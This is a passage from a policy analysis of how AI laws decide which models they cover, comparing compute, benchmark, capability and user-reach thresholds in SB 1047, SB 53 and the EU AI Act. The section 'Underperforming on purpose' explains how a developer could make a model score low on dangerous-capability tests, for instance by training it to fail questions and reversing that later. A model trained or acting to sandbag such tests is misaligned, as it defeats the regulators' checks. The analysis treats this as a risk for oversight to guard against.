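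This made exemptions transferable. If a leading company paid for a thorough, expensive evaluation and showed that its model was safe, every company with a weaker model could rely on the result by comparing ordinary scores. A company that claimed the exemption had to certify its reasons under penalty of perjury. If it made an honest mistake, it could stay within the law by reporting the error within 30 days of finishing training and shutting the model down until it met the other duties.

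The chain had two weaknesses. First, a model built for biology could score lower than a chatbot on every general test and still contain more knowledge about viruses. Newsom later raised a similar concern about small, specialised models. Second, the chain would end at the first leading model that turned out to be dangerous. After that, any model of similar strength would need its own evaluation, however small its developer.

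The clause and the exemption depended on each other. The clause covered small models that had caught up with the 2024 level of performance, and the exemption excluded those that had since fallen behind safe frontier models. The legislature removed both in June 2024.

### Why the clause went

Wiener announced the change at a town hall, where he told critics that "we're not looking to cover folks who are creating smaller models", according to Transformer's report *Wiener*. The text that the California Legislature filed on 5 June removed the performance clause and limited the bill to models whose 10^26 operations or more cost over $100 million. Later that month, the Assembly committee's amendments removed the exemption too. OpenAI announced o1 in September, after the bill had passed, so reasoning models played no part in the decision.

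The main objection was that the clause would catch smaller models over time, a fear reported in *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. Some critics also thought it anti-competitive, because a small company that found a cheap way to match the leaders would have had to bear the same compliance costs. The obvious reply is that a dangerous ability poses the same risk however little it cost to develop.

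The fear about smaller models was well founded, as simple arithmetic shows. Assume that better methods halve the compute needed for a given result every nine months, and that the compute a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, the rates quoted earlier. Assume also that 10^26 operations cost between $70 million and $146 million in 2024. The two versions of the bill then drift apart, leaving aside the inflation adjustment to the $100 million:

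| | Compute that triggers duties, with the performance clause | With the cost condition instead |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | 10^26 | 1.0 to 1.4 × 10^26 |
| End of 2026 | About 10^25 | 1.6 to 3.3 × 10^26 |
| Mid-2029 | About 10^24 | 3.6 to 7.4 × 10^26 |

By 2029 the two lines would differ by a factor of several hundred. thezvi said the switch turned a law that grew stronger with time into one that grew weaker, and he blamed industry lobbying. But he hoped the practical loss would be small, because a model just under $100 million would soon be well behind the largest ones and could have claimed the exemption anyway.

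The critics could have made a similar calculation for their side. At the end of 2028 the clause would have applied from about 1.6 × 10^24 operations. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 by then, with the number growing faster each year. Because the clause's threshold would have been lower, it would have covered well over 165 models. Most might have qualified for the exemption, but only if their developers filed a certificate under penalty of perjury.

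Opponents kept attacking the benchmark clause after it was removed. In August, THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) quoted the AI Alliance, an industry group backed by Meta and IBM, complaining that the bill relied on "undefined benchmarks". The Alliance also thought the bill would freeze open-source AI at its 2024 level. The complaint about vagueness was fair to the April text, but by August the bill contained no benchmarks.

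Transformer suggested reviving the performance clause after o1, and later models show what it might have added. GPT-4.5 is the closest available comparison for applying the clause, since OpenAI probably trained it largely in 2024 and probably with more than 10^26 operations. GPT-5 outperformed it on many tasks, very likely with less compute. The clause would therefore have given a regulator good grounds for covering GPT-5 even if its training had used fewer than 10^26 operations. Under the final bill, coverage would have depended only on the company's count of operations and dollars.

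### Ranking models against each other

A fixed standard like "2024" becomes easier to meet every year. Sara Hooker proposed instead scrutinising the top 5 to 10 percent of each year's models. In Cohere's version for policymakers, a regulator would rank models on regularly updated benchmarks for capability, safety or risk. Cohere would also rank each kind of model separately, because language models use far more compute than models for code or biology and would fill most of a single list.

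What goes into Hooker's index would depend on a government's concerns. If the government worries about biological weapons, the index should include tests of biological knowledge. The index could also include a measure of general quality, such as how often people prefer a model's answers to open-ended questions. Cohere adds measures unrelated to the model's scores, such as where companies use the model and how many people it affects.

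A percentile depends on which models are in the ranking, and Hooker's proposal relies on annual reporting without settling who must report. If a regulator ranked only the 165 models forecast to exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, the top 5 to 10 percent would be 8 to 17 models. If it ranked the 80,000 modified versions of Llama that Hugging Face listed, the top 5 percent would be 4,000. The regulator therefore needs an easily applied rule for deciding who reports, and a compute threshold is the obvious candidate. A company could also dilute the ranking by releasing many weak models.

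Rank is also the wrong measure if the concern is a particular ability. A model that can help an amateur build a weapon is no safer after twenty others overtake it, and in a year when no model is dangerous, the ranking would still select some. The predictable workload that Hooker valued would help a regulator with ten evaluators, but that benefit concerns staffing more than danger.

### Testing for a particular danger

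A capability threshold avoids the problem of rank. AI companies already use such thresholds in their own safety policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2023) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2024) describe abilities that would call for stronger safeguards and commit each company to testing for them. OpenAI graded each kind of risk from low to critical and allowed itself to release models rated medium or below. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, a group of companies promised governments that they would define the level at which severe risks would be intolerable. California's SB 53 later required large developers to publish their capability thresholds.

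OpenAI calls its grades risk thresholds, but *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that they are capability thresholds because they describe what the model can do. Risk also depends on a model's users and on society's defences, so even a perfect capability test would measure risk imperfectly.

To turn such a threshold into law, a legislature has to define the ability. SB 1047's drafts defined a "hazardous capability" as a model's ability to help cause harms such as mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or $500 million of damage through attacks on critical infrastructure. The ability counted only if the harm would be significantly more difficult to cause without a model covered by the bill. To test this, an evaluator might give one group of people the model and another group only older tools, then compare how far each group gets.

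The result depends heavily on which older tools are used for comparison. In April the comparison was with people who had no covered model. The June draft changed this to people who could use models that had earned an exemption. As stronger exempt models spread, this second group could have done more without the new model, so an ability that counted as hazardous one year might not have counted the next. That is reasonable if the ability really is available elsewhere, but it means that even a capability threshold changes over time.

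Ord's proposal to test models with a large inference budget responds more directly to o1. The law would then cover a small model that becomes dangerous only after hours of reasoning, and none of the compute thresholds could ensure that.

### Compute selects, evaluation decides

Neither Ord's tests nor the companies' own can work as the only trigger, because someone must first decide which models to test. As Transformer argued, testing every new model would mean thousands of needless evaluations that many startups could not afford. A government institute could examine the 33 models above 10^25 operations on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, but nobody could examine tens of thousands of modified Llamas.

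The usual answer is the two-stage scheme described earlier, in which compute selects the models and evaluations determine the restrictions. Heim and Koessler, Pistillo and Villalobos, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* all support some version of it. Their agreement is not independent, since most of them rely on Heim and Koessler's work, but the reasoning is sound. As *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* puts it, compute, capability and risk thresholds "are not substitutes for each other".

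SB 1047 followed this design. In the final text, which the California Legislature passed in August 2024, compute and cost determined which models the bill covered, and the developer's assessment of each model determined whether it could release that model. Ari Kagan of Economic Security Project Action, one of the bill's sponsors, explained at Wiener's town hall that companies would have extra obligations only if they found extreme risks. In his veto message, Newsom contrasted size with actual risk but took little account of the assessment.

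Regulators could also use evaluations to recalibrate the compute threshold, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes as part of a plan to halt dangerous AI development. The paper rejects evaluations as the main trigger because no set of tests can cover every risk, including those nobody has thought of. A regulator could test models of different sizes each year, find the smallest one with a dangerous ability, and set the threshold some way below it. The threshold would then be based on the kind of evidence that Hooker found missing from the existing laws.

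The companies' frameworks combine compute and testing in a similar way. In the early versions, OpenAI planned new evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled, Anthropic after a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind after a sixfold one. Testing during training partly answers the objection that results arrive only afterwards, because a company that finds a worrying ability in a partly trained model can stop the run or tighten security before it ends. A regulator still cannot use these tests to identify in advance which runs need strong security from the first day.

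The performance clause was meant to solve the timing problem by relying on a forecast. Hooker's review of the evidence suggests that such forecasts would have been unreliable, and more so for some abilities than others. Coding ability has risen predictably with compute across ten orders of magnitude, while other abilities have risen erratically, and researchers often fit their curves to fewer than a hundred models. A forecast of a general score might have been good enough to decide who files a report, but a forecast of whether a model could design a pathogen would not have been.

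The two-stage scheme evaluates only models above a compute threshold, so it can clear a large model that proves harmless but would miss a dangerous small one, however good the evaluations are. DeepSeek-R1 would have fallen below both the European and the American thresholds. Heim and Koessler themselves wrote that other measures become relevant to the extent that compute becomes a worse proxy for risk, and o1 and R1 met that condition at least in part.

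A general benchmark could fill this gap with a modest burden on developers. A regulator could require evaluations of every model above 10^25 operations, and of any model between 10^24 and 10^25 that scored close to the leading models on a published set of tests. Pistillo and Villalobos counted fewer than 40 organisations that had trained a model above 10^24, so few would have had to report scores. R1 would easily have qualified for evaluation. This proposal is close to the clause that California removed, with a floor that excludes the smallest developers. The floor also limits the harm from a badly chosen benchmark, since the worst result would be an unnecessary evaluation.

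### What the score depends on

Any trigger based on scores needs rules for the test, because the same model can score very differently depending on how well testers prompt it, whether they give it tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter, and whether they train it a little further. SB 1047's April draft dealt with this by counting abilities even if they appeared only after outside experts had modified the model to bring them out. It also required developers to describe their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and to allow a margin for safety. These requirements applied to evaluations, but the performance clause had no such rules for benchmarks.

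The number of attempts can affect a benchmark score as much as the model does. Brown and colleagues tested a DeepSeek model on fixing software bugs. It did far worse than the best system of the time when given one attempt at each bug, but better when given 250. If a law had set its trigger at that system's score, the number of attempts the tester chose would have determined whether the model met it.

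The number of tokens a model may use for reasoning can also determine whether it meets a benchmark trigger. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, models trained with about 10^24 operations could match the 70% that larger models scored on GPQA, but only with about 14 times as many tokens. A 70% trigger would therefore catch only the larger models if the test set a tight token limit, and both groups if it set none.

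Ord's large inference budget is the right response, but a law would have to specify how large. One option is to raise the budget until the score stops improving, which could become very expensive if gains don't level off. Another is to test at the largest budget the company sells, as Caparelli Piochi proposed, though the owner of an open model can exceed that limit. Falling prices are a problem for both. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability drops five- to tenfold a year, so a test that spends $100 on a task shows what an attacker could do a year later for $10 to $20. The tester therefore has to spend much more than a typical user would pay today.

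Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. Meta's largest model had already scored 87.3% on MMLU in 2024, leaving little room to distinguish better models. Two years later, the four main benchmarks in Ruiloba Portilla's analysis included neither MMLU nor MATH, and only the hardest questions from GPQA. A law that set its reference models in 2024 and relied on commonly used benchmarks would soon have had to compare new models with old ones on tests the old ones had never been given. A regulator could solve this by running the new tests on an open model such as Llama, whose weights no company can withdraw.

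Questions can also leak into training data, which inflates a model's score. This error is fairly harmless for a trigger, because it brings a weaker model under the law by mistake and gives the developer a reason to clean its data. Using new questions each year reduces leakage, but scores on a small set of questions are noisy. The AIME has 30 problems a year, so each one is worth more than three percentage points.

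### Underperforming on purpose

A developer can try to avoid a trigger by making its model score badly. This was one of Heim and Koessler's reasons for preferring compute. The developer could test with poor prompts, withhold tools, or train the model to refuse or fail certain questions and reverse that training later.

The risk that a developer would hide its model's strength to avoid regulation depends on the kind of test. Companies sell their models partly on general benchmark scores, so a developer that scored low on purpose would make its product look worse. It could try to show the regulator one set of results and its customers another, but anyone with access to the released model could expose the difference by running the benchmark. Dangerous-capability tests lack this safeguard, because no company gains customers by announcing that its model is good at helping people make nerve agents,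 and a low score brings both fewer duties and better publicity.

For that reason, the developer's own result is weak evidence at the second stage unless outsiders can check it. SB 1047's April draft made it perjury to submit a false certificate and counted capabilities that third-party experts could elicit from the model. The final bill required an outside auditor from 2026. An auditor who sees only the company's reports can check that it ran the tests it described, but not whether it tried hard enough to make the model succeed. To check that, someone independent has to rerun the tests with access to the model's weights, or at least to a version without safeguards.

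## What did the EU do with its threshold?

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, six weeks before OpenAI announced o1. It already let the European Commission place a model in the systemic-risk category for its benchmark results or number of users as well as its training compute, which was much of what critics of compute thresholds went on to propose. In 2025 the Commission explained which operations count towards the 10^25 threshold, and outside experts advised it on whether that threshold was right and how the other criteria might work.

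### How a model enters the category

According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* page, exceeding the 10^25 threshold only creates a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities. A model poses systemic risk if it has such capabilities, judged by "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can make this decision, called a designation, on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a body of independent experts.

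Annex XIII, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*, lists the criteria the Commission must consider before designating a model: its number of parameters, the quality or size of its training data, its training compute, its kinds of input and output, its benchmark and evaluation results, its reach in the EU market, and its number of registered end-users. The law presumes a high reach once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. Inference compute is not a criterion, though longer reasoning would affect the benchmark results.

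Under Article 51, the Commission must also update the thresholds and add benchmarks when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The Commission makes these changes through delegated acts, which take effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. California's expert advisers later recommended this kind of flexibility to the state legislature.

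According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model has crossed or will cross 10^25 operations. Because companies plan large training runs in advance, the Commission expects an estimate before pre-training starts. A developer whose model is below the threshold generally has no duty to notify, however capable the model is, until a delegated act adds another trigger. The Commission has to find such a model itself and make the case for designating it.

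If DeepSeek-R1 matched the most advanced models of its day, as its scores suggested, a literal reading of Article 51 would already have put it in the systemic-risk category, because the law defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with those models. But the Commission had not yet specified the tests for that comparison when it published its guidelines, so a company in DeepSeek's position had no official score to check its model against and no presumption to rebut.

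### How a developer can get out

A developer whose model exceeds the threshold of 10^25 FLOP can argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The developer bears the burden of proof and should submit benchmark results, or forecasts if training has not finished. The Commission then compares the model with the most advanced models at that time. It says that the level of capability that counts as high-impact is not fixed, and that it will consider how far a model exceeds the compute threshold.

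This procedure partly substitutes for raising the threshold. A developer whose model took 1.1 × 10^25 operations to train could point out that Grok 4 took some 45 times as much compute. But the developer would still have to file that argument and meet all the systemic-risk duties until the Commission agreed. SB 1047's early drafts made exemption easier for developers of weaker models by letting them certify it themselves.

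Under the guidelines, a developer cannot keep a model out of the category by pointing to its safety measures, because the Commission treats these as ways of managing a risk that the model still poses. If the Commission accepts a developer's argument that a model does not belong there, the developer must notify the Commission again when the relevant facts change. A developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons.

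### Which operations count

The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, although they do not bind developers and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Under the guidelines, developers should generally count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. This rule comes from a recital, an explanatory passage at the start of the Act, which covers activities meant to improve a model "prior to deployment", such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

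The guidelines' general rule covers reinforcement learning, although they do not mention it by name. The compute used to update the model's parameters counts, and so does the compute the model uses to write its attempts, because those attempts are training data that the company keeps private. For private synthetic data, a developer must also count the compute used to generate data it then discarded. If a model writes 100 answers and the developer trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts.

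Several other kinds of compute do not have to be included:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- evaluations and red-teaming
- experiments that only taught the researchers something
- training a helper model, such as a reward model that grades the attempts
- training a larger model from which the new one learns by distillation

Epoch AI had raised a question about the larger models that might have generated GPT-5's data, and the distillation exclusion settles it in the developer's favour. Pistillo and Villalobos had recommended a stricter test for distilled models. The guidelines exclude the compute for training a reward model but do not mention the compute for running it, which probably counts under the general rule.

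Developers may estimate the total from chip use or from the model's design. The design-based estimate uses the formula applied earlier to Meta's model, six operations per parameter per token. Developers should aim to be within 30% of the true figure. The count continues after release because the Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after its large pre-training run as part of one lifecycle. A company that keeps improving the same base model therefore keeps adding to one total.

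### A reasoning model built on a smaller base

Suppose a company has a base model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 6.7 trillion tokens, and wants to turn it into a reasoning model. It first uses reinforcement learning, in which the model generates a trillion tokens of attempts at problems and the company trains it on them. The company then has the model generate 1.5 trillion tokens of worked solutions and trains it on the best tenth. Soon after release, users generate a trillion tokens a day. Generating a token takes two operations per parameter, and training on one takes six.

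| Step | Operations | Counts? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 8.0 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Writing the attempts | 4.0 × 10^23 | Yes |
| Training on the attempts | 1.2 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Writing all the worked solutions | 6.0 × 10^23 | Yes |
| Training on the tenth it kept | 1.8 × 10^23 | Yes |
| Training a reward model (assumed) | 3.0 × 10^23 | No |
| Answering users for a year | 1.5 × 10^26 | No |
| **Total that counts** | **1.04 × 10^25** | |

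The base model was 20% below the threshold. Reinforcement learning brought the total to 9.6 × 10^24, and the worked solutions pushed it over. Without the solutions the company discarded, the total would have been about 9.9 × 10^24, just under the threshold. The company could also have stayed below by publishing the solutions it trained on, because the guidelines would then have let it leave out the compute for generating them. The excess is well within the 30% margin, so a regulator could not easily show that a slightly lower estimate was made in bad faith.

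Answering users took fourteen times as much compute as everything that counted, and none of it affected the model's legal position.

The example is deliberately close to the threshold. The guidelines bring some reasoning models over it, mainly those whose base model was nearly there already. R1, which made the gap widely known, remains below it, since its total of about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP would have to nearly triple to reach 10^25.

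### When another company does the training

If a company modifies a model that another company trained, the Commission treats it as the provider of a new model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the second company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

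The Commission chose a relative measure because a large model takes more compute than a small one to train on the same data. It admitted that few modifications currently meet the test and called the rule forward-looking. Pistillo and Villalobos had proposed counting fine-tuning above 15% of the original compute, less than half the EU's figure.

In the example, the post-training took 2.4 × 10^24 operations, about 30% of the base model's compute. If a second company had done it, neither company would have crossed its threshold. The first would have released a model trained with 8.0 × 10^24 operations, and the second would have used less than a third of that compute to modify it. The finished model would be identical to the one in the table, yet neither company would have systemic-risk duties for it. The one-third figure is only an indicator, so the Commission could still object that learning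 to reason is a significant change in capability. It could also designate the model.

R1's post-training would also have stayed below the one-third threshold if another company had done it. According to a study for the Commission discussed below, DeepSeek spent about 20% of R1's total compute on post-training, or about a quarter of what it had spent on the base model.

The test allows extensive modification of large models. Meta's largest Llama 3 model took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, so a company could use up to 1.3 × 10^25 operations to modify it, more than the systemic-risk threshold, before meeting the test. At the prices and efficiency assumed earlier, that would cost about $19 million. The Assembly committee objected to SB 1047's fine-tuning threshold because far less training can change a model's behaviour, and the same objection applies here.

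### What the Commission's experts recommended on compute

Between September 2024 and June 2025, the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, consulted a pool of 15 outside experts on how to classify models. It published six of their studies in October 2025 (Joint Research Centre, 2025). The studies are advice and do not state the Commission's position.

In 2024, Lennart Heim and Koessler argued for counting only pre-training compute. Heim then co-authored *Training Compute Thresholds: Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), which recommended counting by default all compute that directly contributes to the model's parameter updates. He and his co-authors cited R1's 20% share as a sign of how quickly practice had changed, and wrote that they would probably not have expected it a year earlier.

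The study excludes inference for users because the techniques are applied downstream of the developer, but it counts inference that is part of training. Its example is AlphaGo Zero, whose search procedure used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to choose each move, while training on that move took about 10^11. The search used about 540 times as much compute as the learning, so counting only parameter updates would miss nearly all of the compute. If language-model developers adopt the loop that Ord described, in which a model learns from its own long reasoning, the EU's total would include the compute used for that reasoning.

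The study's definition is narrower than the Commission's on synthetic data. It treats data that could train any model as an ordinary dataset and excludes the compute used to generate it. The worked solutions in the example might qualify, which would lower the total to 9.8 × 10^24, below the threshold. The Commission's broader rule is harder to game in this respect, but it requires companies to track every discarded answer.

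Erben and colleagues also recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year. They thought 10^25 would capture older models that probably pose no systemic risk, and wanted regulators to concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Their forecast of how many models would exceed 10^25 by August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007 across three dates.

The recommended number does not fit the stated aim very well, at least for 2025. On Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, only two models had estimates above 10^26. Adding Grok 4 and the higher estimate for GPT-4.5 makes four, well short of ten. The study's alternative, a threshold fixed at a tenth of the largest known run, would have been about 5 × 10^25 after Grok 4. It would have moved whenever a company announced a bigger run, and the authors worried that leading laboratories could time their announcements to influence it.

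According to the study, compute thresholds would fail altogether if companies kept improving the same base models with post-training that used little compute, because capabilities would rise while total compute hardly changed. The study found no sign of this yet. OpenAI's GPT-5, released two months before the study came out, looked rather like an example of this, although Epoch AI expected the drop in compute to be temporary.

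Erben and colleagues argued that the threshold need not fall as algorithms improve, because the Commission can individually designate small models that prove dangerous. This argument holds only if the Commission has the staff and the tests to find them.

### Benchmarks, users and safety tests

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, proposed such a test. A regulator would run a model on six benchmarks, covering general knowledge, science, mathematics, programming and longer agent tasks, and combine the results into one score. To choose the weights, they used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the combination of scores that accounts for most of the variation between models. With four of the benchmarks and data on more than 30 models, the formula was

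score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25,

where each result is a fraction between 0 and 1. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, HumanEval is a set of short programming tasks, and the other two tests use only their hardest questions. GPT-4o scores 0.99, which the study uses as an illustrative threshold.

The formula's total rises sharply when a model's reasoning scores improve. A model that scored 70% on MMLU-Pro, 45% on GPQA, 50% on MATH and 88% on HumanEval would have a total of 0.93, just below GPT-4o's. If post-training raised its GPQA score to 65% and its MATH score to 75%, the total would be 2.16, more than twice the threshold, even if the company added only a few percent to its training compute.

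To avoid running the full set of tests on weak models, the study suggests stopping if a model scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro, or if it then does badly on GPQA and MATH. Regulators would update the tests and the reference model every six months. The choice of reference model would matter a great deal, because o1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which the study also mentions as candidates, are both stronger than GPT-4o.

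As a rough guide, Hobbhahn and colleagues would exclude or shorten any benchmark that costs more than $1,000 to run or takes one person more than three days. This protects small developers but also limits how long a reasoning model can think during the test. The instructions call for step-by-step reasoning and, on most tests, an average of three runs, but set no budget for reasoning tokens. Ord's proposal to test models with a large inference budget would need a different rule.

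*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, also supported compute as an imperfect measure for now and asked for an optional test based on capabilities. The final guidelines kept compute even for deciding whether a model is general-purpose, and set that threshold at 10^23 operations for models that generate language, images or video. The draft figure was 10^22, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two texts by the law firm Orrick. In a footnote to the guidelines, the Commission says it may use benchmarks for this purpose in future.

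The Act's criteria on users are the closest it comes to Caputo's idea of counting all of a model's inference, and they measure popularity directly, so nobody has to add up operations. In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) proposed that companies offering a model should report its monthly number of users, and that reach should become a relevant factor somewhere in the millions. They are concerned about bias, such as a popular chatbot gradually shifting its users' political views, which a model can do without being especially capable. They doubt that reach alone could cause a catastrophe. A reach criterion would cover popular models but miss a little-known one that is good at hacking.

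Capability scores also miss some dangers. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) recommended combining these scores with tests of harmful behaviour. A model with middling general scores could then still enter the category if it readily helped with cyberattacks. A cheap first round of tests would exempt most weak models from the expensive ones, but Vanschoren conceded that many safety benchmarks were still immature.

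Vanschoren drew on the third draft of the Code of Practice, which describes how developers in the systemic-risk category can meet their duties. The draft called for several kinds of evaluation, including question sets, red-teaming and studies of how much a model helps people, with results that hold in real-world conditions. For a reasoning model, that implies testing with at least the thinking time and tools that customers get, much as Caparelli Piochi later proposed. But the Code's evaluation duties start only after a model enters the category, so they cannot bring a smaller model into it if that model becomes dangerous when it thinks for longer.

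### The threshold in 2026

The EU kept its threshold at 10^25, despite the experts' advice to raise it. It amended the AI Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to its digital laws, but the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 marks no amendment to Article 51, which contains the classification rule. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, says the Act will now take full effect in 2028.

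The larger change that summer was that the Commission could begin enforcing the duties for general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A developer that crosses the threshold and fails to notify the Commission can be fined for that alone.

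The Commission has few people for this work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put its evaluation unit at 36 staff, about one for each of the 33 models above 10^25 on Epoch AI's list from a year earlier. The same staff would presumably have to test any smaller model the Commission wanted to designate, without a notification from the developer to start from.

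The guidelines also bear on Ord's worry that a company could build powerful models for internal use without any oversight. They treat a model as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes essential to providing a product or service to others. Andrš (2026) concluded in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies cannot assume a model they keep in-house falls outside the Act. It is less clear whether the rule covers a model used only to generate training data for its successor, and the Court of Justice may have to decide.

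Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring into compliance any model they placed on the EU market before August 2025, and this extension covers the model's whole lifecycle. Read literally, the rule would also give the extension to a new reasoning model that a company builds on a base it released in 2024. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so the later deadline would apply to it even if the Commission designated it. If the compute needed for a given result keeps halving every nine months, another developer will be able to match R1 by August 2027 with about a tenth of its training compute.

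## What did California and other US lawmakers adopt?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the most advanced AI models. All three use a threshold of 10^26 training operations, as President Biden's 2023 order did, and none has a trigger based on inference, benchmarks or measured capabilities. California's law, SB 53, also counts the compute a developer uses after pre-training, and its heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. In the summer of 2025, the legislature worked on a broader version that would also have imposed duties for a company's smaller models once it had trained one very large model.

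### What the governor's experts advised

The working group that Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 released a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 comments and published the final California Report in June. The report's chapter on scope compares four things a law could measure.

| What the law measures | Example for AI | Existing law of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | Firms with ten or fewer employees skip some workplace-injury records |
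| Cost | Training compute | Plants need a clean-air permit above 100 or 250 tons of pollutant a year |
| The model | Score on finding software vulnerabilities | Children's products may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead |
| Impact | Number of commercial users | The EU's Digital Services Act adds duties at 45 million monthly users |

The group advised lawmakers to choose a threshold that fits the law's purpose. For example, a law meant to protect startups could base its threshold on the number of employees, while one meant to prevent misuse could base it on tests for the dangerous ability. The group also advised lawmakers to consider when a developer will know the figure, how hard it is to measure, and whether anyone outside the company can check it. A company that learns only after release that it is covered cannot change how it handled its training data, which limits what the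 law can require. To show why outside checks matter, the group cited an earlier New York AI rule that let companies decide for themselves whether they were covered, and under which outsiders saw little sign of compliance.

Ordinary measures of company size did worst in this comparison. A headcount test would miss companies like DeepSeek, which was small but had a hugely influential model, and Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, which have few employees compared with most large corporations. It would also cover an established firm in another industry that was only trying out AI. The group warned only against customary measures that ignore how the AI industry works, which left room for a test based on something like AI spending.

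The group judged training compute to be probably the best of the cost measures, since dataset size and money spent are harder to compare between developers. It saw the same practical advantages as Heim and Koessler and the same weaknesses as later critics, including the shift towards inference compute. A count of operations also ignores how many people use a model and for what. The group concluded that compute thresholds, "if … used at all", may work best as an inexpensive first filter for finding developers that deserve a closer look.

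In principle the group preferred tests of risk and measures of impact, which are closer to what safety laws are meant to address. But it doubted that enough trustworthy evaluations existed, and it noted that the developer of an open model may not know who uses it. Some commenters called compute necessary and others wanted the group to dismiss it more firmly, though all acknowledged that it had serious flaws. The group criticised reliance on compute alone more strongly in the final version than in the draft.

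### Keeping a definition up to date

Arnold and Bernardo (2025), who work at the Institute for Law & AI but wrote in a personal capacity, sent the group comments titled *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*. They thought the draft underrated the need to update thresholds. In their view, any threshold goes out of date by default and may come to cover large models that have proved harmless, miss small ones that have become dangerous, or both.

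Arnold and Bernardo named three reasons why legislators hesitate to let an agency change a definition. Companies fear surprises, legislators fear that the agency will extend the law to things they never meant to regulate, and the agency may lack the expertise. Arnold and Bernardo suggested reviews on a fixed timetable, a designated body with access to experts, and a clause stating the purpose of any update. The clause might limit changes to the most advanced models in some field, or to models that substantially raise a specified risk.

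They added that the final SB 1047 had no way to update its thresholds beyond an inflation adjustment. That is too harsh, since a state agency could have revised the operation count, though not the $100 million cost condition.

Arnold and Bernardo still preferred compute to any test of the developer. They argued that more training compute usually gives better results at any fixed amount of inference, and Ruiloba Portilla's data later supported this. They wanted lawmakers to pair compute with capability evaluations, and to make more use of exemptions and lighter duties for small firms instead of continuing to argue about one number.

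### Regulating the company instead of the model

Three weeks after the California Report, the Carnegie Endowment published *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), which proposed instead that a law should apply to companies based on how much they spend on AI, regardless of which models they build. Dean Ball had criticised compute thresholds since 2024 and co-wrote the paper before joining the White House science office. Ketan Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale.

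They had no objection to proxies, which the law uses all the time. Their complaint was that training compute had become a bad one and would be hard to define. They listed cases a statute would have to settle:

- whether to count the compute that generates synthetic training data
- whether to count a stretch of training twice if the run fails and restarts from a saved copy
- what to count if models keep learning after release
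- how to treat a small model whose design a larger, covered model helped to discover

If states answered these questions differently, one model could be covered in California and exempt in New York. Companies would have a reason to choose the interpretation that kept them below the threshold, and regulators would have to audit training runs to detect this.

Ball and Ramakrishnan thought a trigger based on dangerous abilities would be worse, because researchers still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. They thought it would also discourage companies from looking for those properties, while the public depends on the companies to find them.

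Ball and Ramakrishnan also argued that some dangers don't come from any single model. A spy could steal a secret training method, or an employee could sabotage the company's safety systems. A developer could run hundreds of small models together, each far below any threshold, or combine a capable agent that knows nothing about pathogens with a weaker model that knows about them. American law already regulates banks and insurers at the level of the firm, because their products change quickly and a failure in the firm's own processes can make a safe product dangerous. They thought AI was more like banking than like drugs, which change slowly enough for regulators to approve them one at a time.

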